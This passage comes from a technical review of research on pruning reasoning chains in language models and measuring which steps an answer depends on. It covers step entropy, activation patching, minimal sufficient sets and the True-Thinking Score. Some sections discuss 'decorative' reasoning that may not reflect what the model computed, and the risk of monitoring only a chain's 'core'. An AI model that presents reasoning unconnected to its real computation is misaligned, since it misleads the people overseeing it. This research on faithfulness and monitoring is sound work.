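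The two studies differ in other ways that could matter, above all in how they score a step. An earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper, *Compressing Chain-of-Thought in LLMs via Step Entropy*, defines a step's entropy only as the sum of its tokens' entropies and ranks steps by that sum. Candussio and colleagues rank by the average. A sum favours long steps, so for the same number of tokens kept, it would select a few long passages where an average might select many short sentences, and long passages may be easier to follow. Candussio and colleagues therefore refute the general idea that unpredictable sentences should be kept, but they don't test the score that Li and colleagues seem to have used. A fair test would compare that score with random choice and with a rule that keeps the longest steps, with each method keeping the same number of tokens.

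How each study cuts the chain adds to this difference. Li and colleagues prune whole paragraphs, which preserves the connections between neighbouring sentences, while Candussio and colleagues prune single sentences, so they can keep a sentence and lose the one that explains it. But random pruning has the same problem, so sentence-level cutting doesn't by itself explain why high-entropy sentences do worse than randomly chosen ones.

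The SKIP placeholder matters less. Candussio and colleagues join the kept sentences without one, but Li and colleagues found little difference when they compared four ways of handling the gaps. With 80% of the steps removed, all four kept the full chain's accuracy of 74%. With 90% removed, accuracy was 70% with the placeholder and 68% with plain deletion, a difference of one problem.

Li and colleagues ran their trial on R1-7B, a DeepSeek model. Candussio and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no DeepSeek models, and R1-7B might differ from the six models they did test. But Li and colleagues present step entropy as a principle that holds across model families, and they include Qwen3-8B among their successes. On every AIME contest, the Qwen3 models on either side of Qwen3-8B in size scored 0.05 to 0.08 lower with step entropy than with random choice. Li and colleagues don't appear to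 have published a reply.

### Numbers among the predictable tokens

Random choice does badly when the selectors pick individual tokens instead of whole sentences, because it leaves disconnected words. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, the area for random choice falls from 0.93 with sentences to 0.49 with tokens. Keeping the tokens with the lowest entropy raises it to 0.82. On the AIME contests, this method gained between 0.27 and 0.36 over random choice for the two Qwen models and Gemma 4 E4B.

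Candussio and colleagues report the same advantage for Gemma 4 26B, but their table doesn't support it. Most of the model's token-level mathematics results match its sentence-level results to two decimal places, which looks like a copying mistake. The gpt-oss models showed little or no advantage.

This seems to support keeping the predictable tokens, the opposite of Li and colleagues' rule. Candussio and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. In mathematical chains, many low-entropy tokens are numbers, which are central to the problem. They suggest that digits score low because a model about to write one has only ten to choose from. That can't be the whole reason, because ten equally likely digits would give 3.3 bits, which is high for one token. Many digits are probably predictable because the earlier text determines them. In the pens chain, the 408 in S4 is copied from earlier text, and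 the 350 follows from the subtraction.

To separate the effect of numbers from that of low entropy, the researchers tested one selector that kept low-entropy tokens but no numbers, and another that kept only numbers. Qwen3-4B's area on AIME 2025 dropped to 0.00 with the first, which is unsurprising because AIME answers are numbers. It dropped to 0.05 with the second, so numbers alone aren't enough either.

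An example from gpt-oss-20b shows why. The problem asks for the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27, or 8 + 9 + 10. When the model was given a tenth of the tokens, chosen for low entropy, it answered 27. Those tokens were a jumble of digits, plus signs and powers. When the tenth was chosen from the numbers alone, the result was an unbroken string of digits in which 27 appeared several times, but nothing marked it as the answer. The model answered 729, which is also a cube and the sum of three consecutive integers, but not the smallest.

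This also bears on a result from Li and colleagues, who found that deleting low-entropy tokens ruins a chain much sooner than deleting low-entropy steps. They attribute this to broken syntax. In five of the six models, keeping only high-entropy tokens did worse than keeping tokens chosen at random on every AIME contest, by 0.10 to 0.40. This leaves out Gemma 4 26B, whose figures are suspect. Because random deletion also breaks the syntax, broken syntax can't explain that gap, but the loss of numbers from the chain can.

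The advantage of low-entropy tokens mostly disappears outside mathematics. On the science questions and logic puzzles, it stayed within 0.05 of zero wherever the results are clear, except for gpt-oss-20b on ZebraLogic, where it reached 0.09. That exception isn't due to numbers, because the advantage was just as large without them.

### Restoring the activations

If numbers matter so much, it is odd that they are useless alone. Candussio and colleagues suspected that the model could no longer tell what each number referred to, and they tested this with activation patching, which overwrites a model's activations in one run with those saved from another. The procedure has four stages:

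1. The model reads its full chain, and the researchers save the activations of every token at every layer.
2. A selector picks the tokens to keep, and these go into a shortened prompt as before.
3. While the model reads the shortened prompt, the researchers overwrite its activations at each kept token, at every layer, with the ones saved from the same token in the full chain.
4. The model writes its answer, drawing on the restored activations.

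The patched and unpatched prompts contain the same text, so any difference in accuracy must come from the activations, which the model computed when the deleted text was still there.

Suppose that only the 408 from S3 of the pens chain survives pruning. If the model processes the pruned text from scratch, 408 is a number with no stated role. But its saved activations were computed with S1 and S2 in the context, so they may encode that 408 is the total number of pens and that the subtraction comes next. They may also encode 350, if the model had already computed it.

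The effect was large. This table shows the share of the chain's tokens that the six models needed, on average, to reach and maintain at least 90% of their full-chain performance on AIME 2025.

| Tokens kept | Text alone | With saved activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | Never reached | 9% |
| Low entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Low entropy, no numbers | Never reached | 70% |
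| High entropy | 93% | 78% |

With their activations restored, the number tokens went from useless to the best choice, and they beat random tokens for every model on all three AIME contests. The low-entropy tokens did well only when they included numbers, which is good evidence for Candussio and colleagues' explanation.

The explanation works best for the AIME, where every answer is a whole number. On MATH-500, patched numbers did better than random tokens in three models and worse in the other three. On ZebraLogic, they did worse in all six, by 0.12 to 0.43. What is worth keeping depends on the subject of the problem, so a fixed rule about numbers would generalize no better than one about entropy.

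Patching also shows that, in pruning generally, the tokens that remain can carry information from the removed text. This is true even when the tokens are chosen at random. Keeping a random 32% of tokens with their original activations gave as much accuracy as keeping a random 73% as plain text.

It is less clear whether the information consists of intermediate results, the plan for the next step or simply the final answer. The selectors could choose tokens from anywhere in the chain, including the end, where the model had often settled on an answer and perhaps written it down. Restoring activations from those late tokens could give the model the answer without any of the working. Limiting the selectors to tokens from before the answer first appeared would help distinguish these possibilities.

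Patching also doesn't show which deleted steps supplied the information, or whether the model used those particular activations when it first answered. The researchers patched a new run, in which most of the text was missing and the model had few other sources. In the original run, the model could have gotten the same information from somewhere else.

Candussio and colleagues conclude that task information is spread across the whole chain. Their results show that it is available at many points, but repetition could produce much the same pattern. If a chain states its answer in four sentences and each has a 30% chance of being kept, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Random pruning would then preserve most correct answers even if it deleted the single passage where all the reasoning took place.

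### Turning points or noise

Researchers disagree about what high entropy in a chain signals. Some think it marks turning points. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Shenzhi Wang, Le Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", the places where the reasoning could go several ways. Most tokens have low entropy and continue the path taken at a fork. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) also treats high-entropy tokens as the structure of the reasoning and predictable ones as mostly grammar. Li and colleagues' method applies the same idea to whole steps.

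Huang, Lu and Zhang (2026), in *PEAR*, treat high entropy as noise. They found that deleting high-entropy tokens could raise accuracy, and designed a training reward that discourages models from producing too many of them. Candussio and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their data but attribute it to the numbers that remain after high-entropy tokens are deleted. Without patching, they found no selector that improved on the full chain across models.

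Both views may be right about different tokens, since entropy doesn't distinguish likely next words that lead to different answers from ones that are synonyms. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, add that a step can have high entropy because the model never learned that kind of task properly, rather than because it faces a real choice.

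In response, some researchers have stopped relying on single scores. In *ARES*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) average entropy over a sliding window and look for stretches where it stays high. Reducing those stretches helped on easier problems but did substantial harm on harder ones, which suggests that whether sustained high entropy marks waste or useful work depends on the problem's difficulty. In *ETR*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward a model during training for how its entropy changes along the chain. They report chains 67% shorter and a 9.9% gain in accuracy for R1-7B over four tests. The entropy trend is therefore useful for training, but it doesn't identify the steps an answer depended on.

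The random-baseline test counts against using high entropy to decide what to keep. It is much weaker evidence about turning points, because a choice can decide the course of the reasoning and still be unnecessary once the model has made it. In the run of the pens chain where the 408 in S2 was little better than a guess and the addition in S3 settled it, the model was about equally likely to open S3 with "check" or to go straight to the subtraction. The rest of the calculation depended on that word, but deleting "check" from the finished chain loses nothing, because the addition it led to is still there.

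A method can also use entropy to find possible turning points without assuming that they matter. *EntroCoT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cuts chains into steps where the model was uncertain. It judges how much each step contributed by having a model continue the reasoning many times and seeing how the results change, not by the step's entropy.

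## Removing steps: what is necessary, what is sufficient and what is redundant

Step entropy can't register whether the answer needed a step. A more direct test is to delete the step and measure how much less probable the answer becomes:

Δ(s) = log p(a | q, R) − log p(a | q, R∖s)

Here q is the question, a is the answer, R is the whole chain and R∖s is the chain without step s. If the model gives 350 a probability of 0.98 after the full pens chain and 0.49 after the chain without S4, S4 scores 1 bit. A score near zero means the step barely changed the answer's probability, and a negative score means the step lowered it.

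### Scores based on likelihood

Two 2025 methods build on this idea using perplexity, the exponential of a text's average negative log-probability per token. Lower perplexity means more probable text. The methods differ in whose perplexity they measure.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMOPro*, score each step by how removing it changes the perplexity of the answer. Their score, PIR, is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's perplexity without the step to its perplexity with the step, which equals Δ(s) divided by the number of tokens in the answer. They use PIR to shorten chains written by DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and a Gemini model, and then train other models on the shortened chains.

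Much of the selection happens before PIR is applied, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet splits each chain into steps and, with the help of rules about wording, sorts them into four kinds: progressive reasoning, verification, trying a second method, and correcting errors. Progressive steps make up 60% to 71% of the tokens and always stay, so PIR ranks only the rest. In the pens chain, PIR could remove S3, the check, but never S2, even in the run where S2 was a guess and the addition in S3 determined the answer.

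Xiao and colleagues report that a model trained on pruned R1 chains scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for one trained on the original chains, and used 15% fewer tokens. The gain is two problems out of 30. This result is evidence about which chains make good training data, and a chain can be good training data even if it lacks the steps that produced its answer.

Cui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use perplexity to choose which steps to remove. Their method, SPIRIT, tries deleting each step in turn and picks the one whose absence leaves the remaining reasoning with the lowest perplexity. It repeats this until perplexity rises too far. If a deletion raises perplexity past a second, lower limit, SPIRIT has a language model merge the steps instead. One of their examples calculates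 the number of students present as 40 − 4 = 36 and then multiplies 36 by 3/4. Deleting the first calculation would leave 36 unexplained, so the model merges the two into (40 − 4) × 3/4 = 27.

This score favours text that reads smoothly, and smoothness is only loosely related to whether the answer depended on a step. Still, it did better than chance in one test. Cui and colleagues used it to shorten the worked examples in a prompt for solving linear equations from seven steps to three. Llama 3.1 70B then solved 95.6% of new problems, compared with 80.4% when they removed steps at random and 99.8% with all seven steps. The model's answers were not longer with the SPIRIT examples than with the randomly shortened ones. But they removed steps from examples for the model to copy, so the test shows which steps are worth demonstrating.

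Two methods score steps with the model that will be trained on the chain. *Your Reasoning Model Knows What Counts* (Ma, Mao et al., 2026) uses the same answer score as PIR and adds a second score, the drop in the next step's log-probability when a step is removed. It keeps a step that helps only the next one if a step important to the answer comes later. *Pru-CoT* (Liu, Ma et al., 2026) instead gives every step a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how far the step's tokens are blended into a meaningless filler. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once to make the solution as probable as possible. A language model then chooses which low-weight steps to delete, removing about a quarter of the chain.

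Adjusting the weights jointly can in principle detect when each of two steps can make up for the loss of the other, which deleting steps one at a time can't. But the weights start at 0.5, which is also the cutoff for deletion. Liu and colleagues expect the weights of redundant steps to stay near 0.5 or fall to zero, so tiny changes may determine which of these steps become candidates for deletion.

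The self-guided method has the better comparison with random deletion. R1-7B got 50.8% on GPQA Diamond and 93.4% on MATH-500 after training on chains pruned by the method's scores, compared with 44.5% and 88.8% after random deletion at the same rate. On GSM8K the two were level. The paper also reports that using the answer score alone does worse than using both scores, but on three of the four tests the table's row for the answer score alone exactly repeats another row's figures. This looks like a copying error, so the second score's contribution remains unclear.

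### A predictable step can still save work

Li and colleagues' lemma implies that a fully predictable step adds no information about the answer beyond what the rest of the chain contains, even if the step saves the model work. The lemma uses Shannon information, which assumes a reader with unlimited computation.

For that reader, the pens problem contains no uncertainty, because seventeen boxes of 24, less 58, can only be 350. No step of the chain can add information. But a model that has to answer immediately might give 350 a probability of 0.35 after reading the question and S1, and 0.96 after also reading S2. S2 then supplies log₂(0.96 / 0.35), or 1.46 bits, even if every token in it was certain.

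This quantity is usable information, which measures how much receiving the step reduces the answer's surprisal for a particular reader. Calculation can create usable information, but not Shannon information. The amount also depends on the reader, so a pocket calculator would gain nothing from S2, and a small language model might gain more than a large one.

Ton and colleagues set out to measure the Shannon kind. They define the information gain of step j as

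I(Y; X_j | X_{j−1}),

where Y is the correct answer and X_j is the state of the reasoning after step j. To estimate it, they train a separate supervisor model to predict the correct answer from the chain so far, and record how much its loss falls when it receives the next step. One of their examples is to find z = 2(u + v) with u = 12 and v = 13. Those values already determine z, so writing down u + v = 25 has a true Shannon gain of zero. If the supervisor's loss falls anyway, it is because the supervisor predicts better once the addition is done. The estimate therefore measures usable information, despite the formula.

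They use the gain to find where a chain goes wrong, assuming that each correct step should help predict the answer. Under their assumptions, once a model reaches a kind of step it never learned, no later step adds information about the right answer. But a correct step that checks an earlier result can also add nothing. If S2 has already made 350 nearly certain, the check in S3 scores about zero, just as a mistake would.

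*Think or Not?* (2025) measures each step's gain without the supervisor. After each step, it computes the entropy of the model's own probabilities for a list of candidate answers, and it counts the fall in entropy as the step's gain. A step that makes the model more certain of a wrong answer also has a positive gain, so the paper adds a version that tracks only the correct answer.

Both methods add steps in the order the model wrote them, so the first appearance of a repeated result gets all the credit. S2 gets the credit for 408 and S3 gets almost none. If the model had written the addition first, the addition would get the credit instead. Deleting steps one at a time treats the two steps alike, but it gives credit to neither.

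### Redundant steps

Let v(K) be the probability that the model answers correctly given only the question and the steps in K. We also choose a threshold, such as 0.8.

- A set of steps is sufficient if v(K) is at least 0.8.
- A step is necessary if removing it from the full chain brings v below 0.8.
- A sufficient set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any one of its steps goes.

A chain can have several minimal sets, and they need not be the same size. The pens chain is a simple case once S4 is out of the way. Since S4 states the answer, any set that includes it is trivially sufficient. These invented probabilities cover the other three steps:

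| Steps the model reads | Probability of 350 |
| --- | --- |
| S1, S2, S3 | 0.97 |
| S1, S3 (S2 deleted) | 0.96 |
| S1, S2 (S3 deleted) | 0.96 |
| S2, S3 (S1 deleted) | 0.96 |
| S2 only | 0.93 |
| S3 only | 0.93 |
| S1 only (S2 and S3 deleted) | 0.35 |
| None | 0.30 |

Deleting either S2 or S3 alone loses 0.015 bits, but deleting both loses 1.47 bits, about fifty times the sum of the two separate losses. No single step is necessary, although the model clearly depends on the chain. S2 and S3 are redundant with each other, and each is a minimal sufficient set by itself.

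If adding steps never does harm, a step is necessary exactly when it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. If a step isn't necessary, the rest of the chain is sufficient and must contain a minimal set without it. Conversely, if some minimal set lacks the step, adding all the other steps to that set preserves the answer, so the step isn't necessary. The number of necessary steps therefore measures how much of the reasoning has no substitute, which may be very little of what the model used. Real models violate the assumption that extra steps are harmless, since adding a misleading step to a sufficient set can change the answer.

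One remedy is to rescore the steps after each deletion. Once S2 is deleted, S3's score rises from 0.015 bits to 1.46, so a second round would keep it. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, apply this to single tokens. In each round they delete the token whose removal least reduces the likelihood of the answer and the remaining reasoning. A ranking made at the start predicted later deletions less well than one updated along the way, so a token's importance depends on which other tokens remain.

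The number of evaluations grows quickly with the length of the chain. Ranking every token in a chain of 500 takes about 125,000, so the study uses only short chains from ordinary instruction-following models. The ranks show which text keeps the likelihood high. In school word problems, this was mostly the symbolic mathematics, while pronouns and other references were removed early. Singh and Hakkani-Tür warn that the ranks aren't causal explanations of what the model computed.

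### Searching for a minimal set

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) looked for minimal sets of sentences in real reasoning chains. They used five models: gpt-oss-20b, the R1 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 7B. They took problems from MATH-500 and HARP, a larger mathematics dataset.

To get clear results, they first kept a chain only if the model finished it, answered correctly, and failed at least four times out of five when made to answer without it. The last condition removes the kind of question that made pruning look so harmless on GSM8K, where QwQ-32B hardly needed its chain.

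Next they deleted what they call shortcut steps: sentences that put the answer in a box, announce it with words such as "So the answer is", or lead the model to the answer even when it reads no other step. S4 would be deleted for the third reason. If the model could no longer answer from the remaining steps, they dropped the chain. The table shows how many HARP problems remained after each stage for three of the models.

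| Stage | gpt-oss-20b | R1-7B | Olmo 3 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems attempted | 5,280 | 4,886 | 4,886 |
| Chain finished | 4,726 | 3,825 | 3,194 |
| Model needed the chain | 4,360 | 3,219 | 2,838 |
| Answer correct | 3,578 | 2,808 | 2,539 |
| Still sufficient without shortcut steps | 2,430 | 938 | 1,087 |

Two-thirds of R1-7B's remaining chains failed the last stage. In those chains, the model could produce its answer on demand only when it had a sentence that stated the answer or came close to it. Li and colleagues' method doesn't try to remove such sentences, so a model that answers correctly from one of their pruned chains may be copying the answer. The last stage also limits the study's results to chains from which a model can recover the answer without finding it written down, and these remained for just 19% of R1-7B's original problems.

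From each surviving chain, Nikankin and colleagues kept only the sufficient prefix, the shortest opening stretch that passes two tests. The first is sufficiency. The model reads the steps, followed by "So the answer is" or a similar prompt, and answers five times:

Sufficiency(T) = (number of correct answers) / 5

The second is attainability, which measures how natural the shortened text is as a continuation of the question x. It compares the perplexity of the chosen steps T with that of the full chain o and that of an immediate statement of the answer, d:

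Attainability(T) = 1 − [PPL(T | x) − PPL(o | x)] / [PPL(d | x) − PPL(o | x)]

If the full chain has a perplexity of 1.5 and the immediate answer has a perplexity of 6.5, a set of steps with a perplexity of 2.5 scores 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Both tests have a pass mark of 0.8. The attainability test is meant to rule out sets that work only because they state the answer outright.

The prefixes contained between 34% and 64% of the steps on average. Cutting the chain there, before the search for redundancy begins, removes most of the checking a model does after reaching its answer. In the pens chain, the prefix would be S1 and S2, so S3 would not be counted.

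The search then removes steps from the prefix one at a time. A deletion stands if the remaining steps pass both tests. Otherwise the step goes back, and the procedure tries it again after other steps have gone. It stops when no single deletion passes. The result depends on the order of the attempts, so the researchers compared three:

1. The activation-based order uses gradients to measure how strongly each step affects the probabilities of later ones. It first discards steps with little direct or indirect influence on the end of the prefix, then tries the rest from least to most influential.
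2. The token-based order comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reads the chain, picks out the steps that contribute and ranks them.
3. The random order ignores content and tries every step.

This table gives the average size of the final set as a percentage of the prefix.

| Model | HARP: activation | Random | Gemini | MATH-500: activation | Random | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
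| gpt-oss-20b | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| R1-1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| R1-7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| R1-14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

Every order removed more than half of the prefix, which is strong evidence that these models can answer from much less than they wrote. But the remaining sets may be a little too small, because a test based on five answers is noisy. A set that leads to the right answer 70% of the time still passes about 53% of the time. With dozens of attempted deletions per chain, some will pass by luck.

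### No sign of a unique core

Nikankin and colleagues call the final set the core of the reasoning and conclude that the activation-based order identifies it best. The margin over random order is small, averaging about 2.5 percentage points. For R1-7B on HARP, where the average prefix has about 51 sentences, it means a final set of roughly 14 sentences, compared with 15 for random order.

Random order even produced a smaller set than activation-based order for Olmo 3 7B on HARP, although the paper states that the activation-based sets are consistently the smallest. An appendix lists that activation-based set as 20.1% of the prefix, not 26.3%, which would reverse the result. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

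Random order does well because the result depends mostly on the tests. The procedure keeps deleting steps until no more can be removed, whatever order it follows. The ranking only determines which minimal set remains.

On the same chains, deleting steps in Gemini's order left sets 5 to 12 points larger than deleting them in random order. If each chain had only one minimal set, and extra steps never did harm, every order would end at that set and the average sizes would be equal. Many chains must therefore have more than one stopping point. Noise in the tests could account for some of the difference, but it would have to make the random-order sets smaller in all ten comparisons.

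The activation-based and random sets are similar in size, but that doesn't show whether they contain the same sentences. Two sets of 14 sentences from a prefix of 51 could be identical or have none in common, and by chance they would share about four. The appendices compare the sizes chain by chain but don't report how much the sets overlap. Running the random search several times on each chain would provide a measure of overlap. Sentences that appeared in every run's set would be good candidates for steps without a substitute. If the sets from different runs shared little more than expected by chance, it would be misleading to call any one of them "the core".

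The paper suggests that it may be better to monitor the core than the whole chain. This would be risky if a chain has many cores. In the pens chain, one search might keep only S2 and another only S3. Someone monitoring S2 would conclude that the model multiplied, while someone monitoring S3 would conclude that it added two partial products. Either step alone leads to 350, so the test gives no reason to prefer one account over the other.

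### Predicting importance from activations

In the second half of the study, Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a model's activations distinguish the important steps. They trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to separate steps in the final activation-based set from steps that the first stage of that search had discarded. There were equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 50%.

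| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Probe, with the question and earlier steps in context | 80% to 84% |
| Probe, with each step processed alone | 57% to 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the full chain | At most 60% |

Because a step's activations depend only on the text so far, the probes can predict whether the step will count as important before the model writes the later steps. They also did much better than a classifier using only surface features such as a step's length, position and number of digits.

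The researchers fed each model's chains to the other models and trained probes on those models' activations. These probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the model that wrote the chain. The other models had only the text, so the text must contain the information about importance that the probes need. This is evidence against the researchers' conclusion that a model's activations contain information about importance that the text alone probably doesn't provide. Gemini's poor score shows that a model asked for a judgement doesn't extract this information from the text.

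Gemini also had a harder task. The probes learned from thousands of labelled steps, while Gemini saw no examples. Its instructions defined a step as essential if a later sentence would lose its logical basis without it or the answer would no longer follow. But the labels came from gradients and a search, so they can differ from what is logically essential. In the paper's printed examples, "Let's compute vectors." is labelled important and "13/9 = 52/36." is labelled removable. Because many minimal sets are possible, some of these labels may reflect the order of deletion more than anything about the step.

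The probes' accuracy is probably somewhat inflated too. The researchers split the data by step, so sentences from one chain could appear in both the training and test sets. A probe could then learn that a particular problem has mostly removable steps. The researchers also reported each probe's best test score over 30 rounds of training. Even an accurate probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information when it answers.

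The researchers couldn't sort the important steps into functional types, and their attempt to translate the probes' weights into words gave meaningless lists. They also changed one step at a time while leaving the rest of the chain alone, either deleting the step, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, or substituting activations averaged over other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, these changes didn't affect whether the model could reach the answer. The researchers attribute this to redundancy. They could also remove large sets of steps together without losing the answer, which supports this explanation.

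### Deleting one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, draw much bolder conclusions from single deletions. They tested 16 models, including many that researchers can reach only through a company's interface. For each chain they measured necessity, the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency, the share of steps that recover the answer alone. They combined them as

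SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

A score near 1 is supposed to indicate genuine reasoning, while a score near 0 is supposed to indicate that the reasoning is decorative. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, with 88.3% necessity and 1.6% sufficiency on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

o4-mini's 1.6% in the sufficiency test most likely means that most of its replies contained no answer the software could read. The prompt contains the review as well as the single step, so a competent model should nearly always repeat its original answer, and even random guessing would match it half the time. To score 1.6% with real answers, o4-mini would have to reverse its verdict almost every time. A limit on output length may have caused the missing answers, since o4-mini's hidden reasoning can reach that limit before the model writes anything visible.

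An unreadable reply would distort both measures in the same direction. It would count as a changed answer in the necessity test and as a failure in the sufficiency test, which together produce a high SLRC. If a fraction b of replies were unreadable and the steps otherwise made no difference, necessity would equal b, sufficiency would equal 1 − b, and the two would add up to 100%. Several of the paper's results come remarkably close:

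| Model and task | Necessity | Sufficiency | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2.5, news topics | 39.0% | 61.0% | 100.0% |
| Nemotron-Ultra, GSM8K | 88.7% | 11.1% | 99.8% |
| R1-70B, GSM8K | 92.5% | 6.7% | 99.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, GSM8K | 28.4% | 70.5% | 98.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, SST-2 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 97.8% |
| R1-70B, SST-2 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 75.6% |

The last row shows that the pattern isn't universal, and there may be other reasons for it. But the software that reads answers has failed at least once. For the sentiment test, it takes the last sentiment word in a reply, so it would read "negative, with nothing positive" as positive. On the news test, an early version searched for category names in a fixed order and counted incidental mentions of "world" as answers. Correcting this raised Claude Opus's accuracy from 27% to 86% and cut its necessity from 73% to 3.5%, which made its reasoning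 appear decorative rather than genuine.

Kimi-K2.5's results without a chain are equally suspicious. It scored 0% on SST-2 under three prompts that asked for a direct answer. Random guessing would get about half of this two-way test right, but Basu and Chakraborty take the 0% as proof that the model can't function without its reasoning. Their "scaffolding" category, in which the chain helps but no particular step matters, relies partly on such figures.

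They also conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes chains genuine. The top scores that support this include o4-mini's. They inferred from the behavior of Grok-4's reasoning mode that it lacked such training, which assumes the conclusion. The rankings aren't safe to use until someone counts the unreadable replies separately.

Better software would not solve the problem of redundancy. Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out redundancy with a bound. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, removing one step disrupts at most one route, so necessity is at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on SST-2 would then imply an absurd number of routes, at least 1,000.

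If necessity is at most 1/k, where k is the number of routes, then k is at most 1 divided by necessity. The inequality therefore sets a maximum number of routes rather than a minimum, and a necessity of 0.1% allows any number up to 1,000, including two. Two routes are enough to bring necessity to zero, because when one fails the other still gives the answer. In the pens chain, S2 and S3 are two such routes to 408. On SST-2, the review in the prompt is another route, and deleting steps from the chain cannot remove it.

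## Altering steps and stopping early: whether the model uses what it has written

Deleting S2 or S3 alone from the pens chain changes almost nothing, because the remaining step still supplies the 408. If both steps contain errors and correcting one of them restores the answer, the model must be using that step. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a score for single steps, the True-Thinking Score. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and a version revised in 2026 covers eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters.

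### Four probabilities for one step

To score a step, Zhao and colleagues cut the chain after it, add the words "The final result is", and record how much probability the model gives to the answer it reached after the full chain. They do this with the text as written, with only the step altered, with only the earlier steps altered, and with both altered. To alter a passage, they add a random offset of up to 3 in either direction to its numbers. If the step they are scoring has no numbers, they delete it instead.

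Let P(c, x) be the probability of the original answer, where c is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered, and x does the same for the step itself. The score is

TTS = ½ ( |P(1,1) − P(1,0)| + |P(0,1) − P(0,0)| ).

The first difference measures how much the answer depends on the step when the earlier steps are sound, and the second measures how much the step can influence the answer when the earlier steps are flawed. Because both differences are taken as absolute values, a step that pushes the model away from its answer counts as much as one that leads towards it.

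This example uses S3, the check in the pens chain, with invented probabilities for 350. The altered S3 reads "check: 342 + 67 = 410", and the altered S2 reads "18 × 22 = 405".

| Earlier steps | S3 as written | S3 altered | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Altered | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

S3 scores (0.06 + 0.58) / 2, or 0.32, whereas deleting it from the intact chain lowered the probability of 350 by only 0.01. In their summary on the forum LessWrong, Zhao and colleagues describe S3's role as an "or", meaning that either the step or the text before it is enough. With an "and" step, the answer needs both the step and the earlier text, and the first difference detects this.

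S2 also gets credit, because the cut comes before S3 is written. S1 contains no numbers to alter, so the two differences for S2 are equal. If 350 has a probability of 0.96 after the correct S2 and 0.10 after the altered one, S2 scores 0.86. This is an improvement on single deletions.

Losing S2 accounts for only 0.61 of that 0.86, because the model still gave 350 a probability of 0.35 when S2 was deleted. The other 0.25 comes from the false product, 405, misleading the model. A model that could have worked out 408 unaided may still use a wrong product that appears in its own text, so a high score shows that the model follows a step but not that it needed the step. Steps without numbers are deleted rather than altered, so they can't mislead the model in this way and will tend to score lower than calculations for that reason alone.

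### How many steps score near zero

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the answer's probability by at most half a percentage point, averaged over the two conditions. *True-Thinking Score (TTS)*, a replication by the AI company Thinking Machines, applied the same threshold to 50 problems from MATH-500.

| Model | Steps scoring 0.005 or less | Measured by |
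| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Nearly 60% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Kimi-K2.6 | About 35% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Nemotron3-Super-120B | Nearly 30% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 59.3% | Thinking Machines |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 55.1% | Thinking Machines |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35.1% | Thinking Machines |

For R1-7B on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 2.3% of steps scored above 0.7. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reported that 30% to 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact", and quoted Weiyan Shi, a co-author of the paper, warning that chains "may not be linked to the final output".

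Larger models appear to waste fewer steps, but each step may just contain more. In the replication, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, wrote 11.3 steps per problem, compared with 31.7 for Qwen3.5-4B and 27.1 for Qwen3.6-27B. Multiplying the number of steps by the average score gives a rough total effect per problem, which was no higher for DeepSeek-V3.1 (1.6) than for Qwen3.5-4B (1.7) or Qwen3.6-27B (2.3).

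The way the chain is split also affects the figures for self-checks. On LessWrong, Zhao and colleagues reported that 12% of self-verification steps from R1-7B and 21% from a small Nemotron model scored below 0.005. Thinking Machines found 36% to 57% in its three models. It attributes much of the difference to its own rule for splitting chains, which can make "Wait, let me re-check" a separate step from the arithmetic that follows.

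### Steps that are needed but score zero

The score measures the probability of the answer immediately after the step. If the model is still too far from the end of its reasoning to give the answer, that probability is already close to zero, so altering the step can't lower it much.

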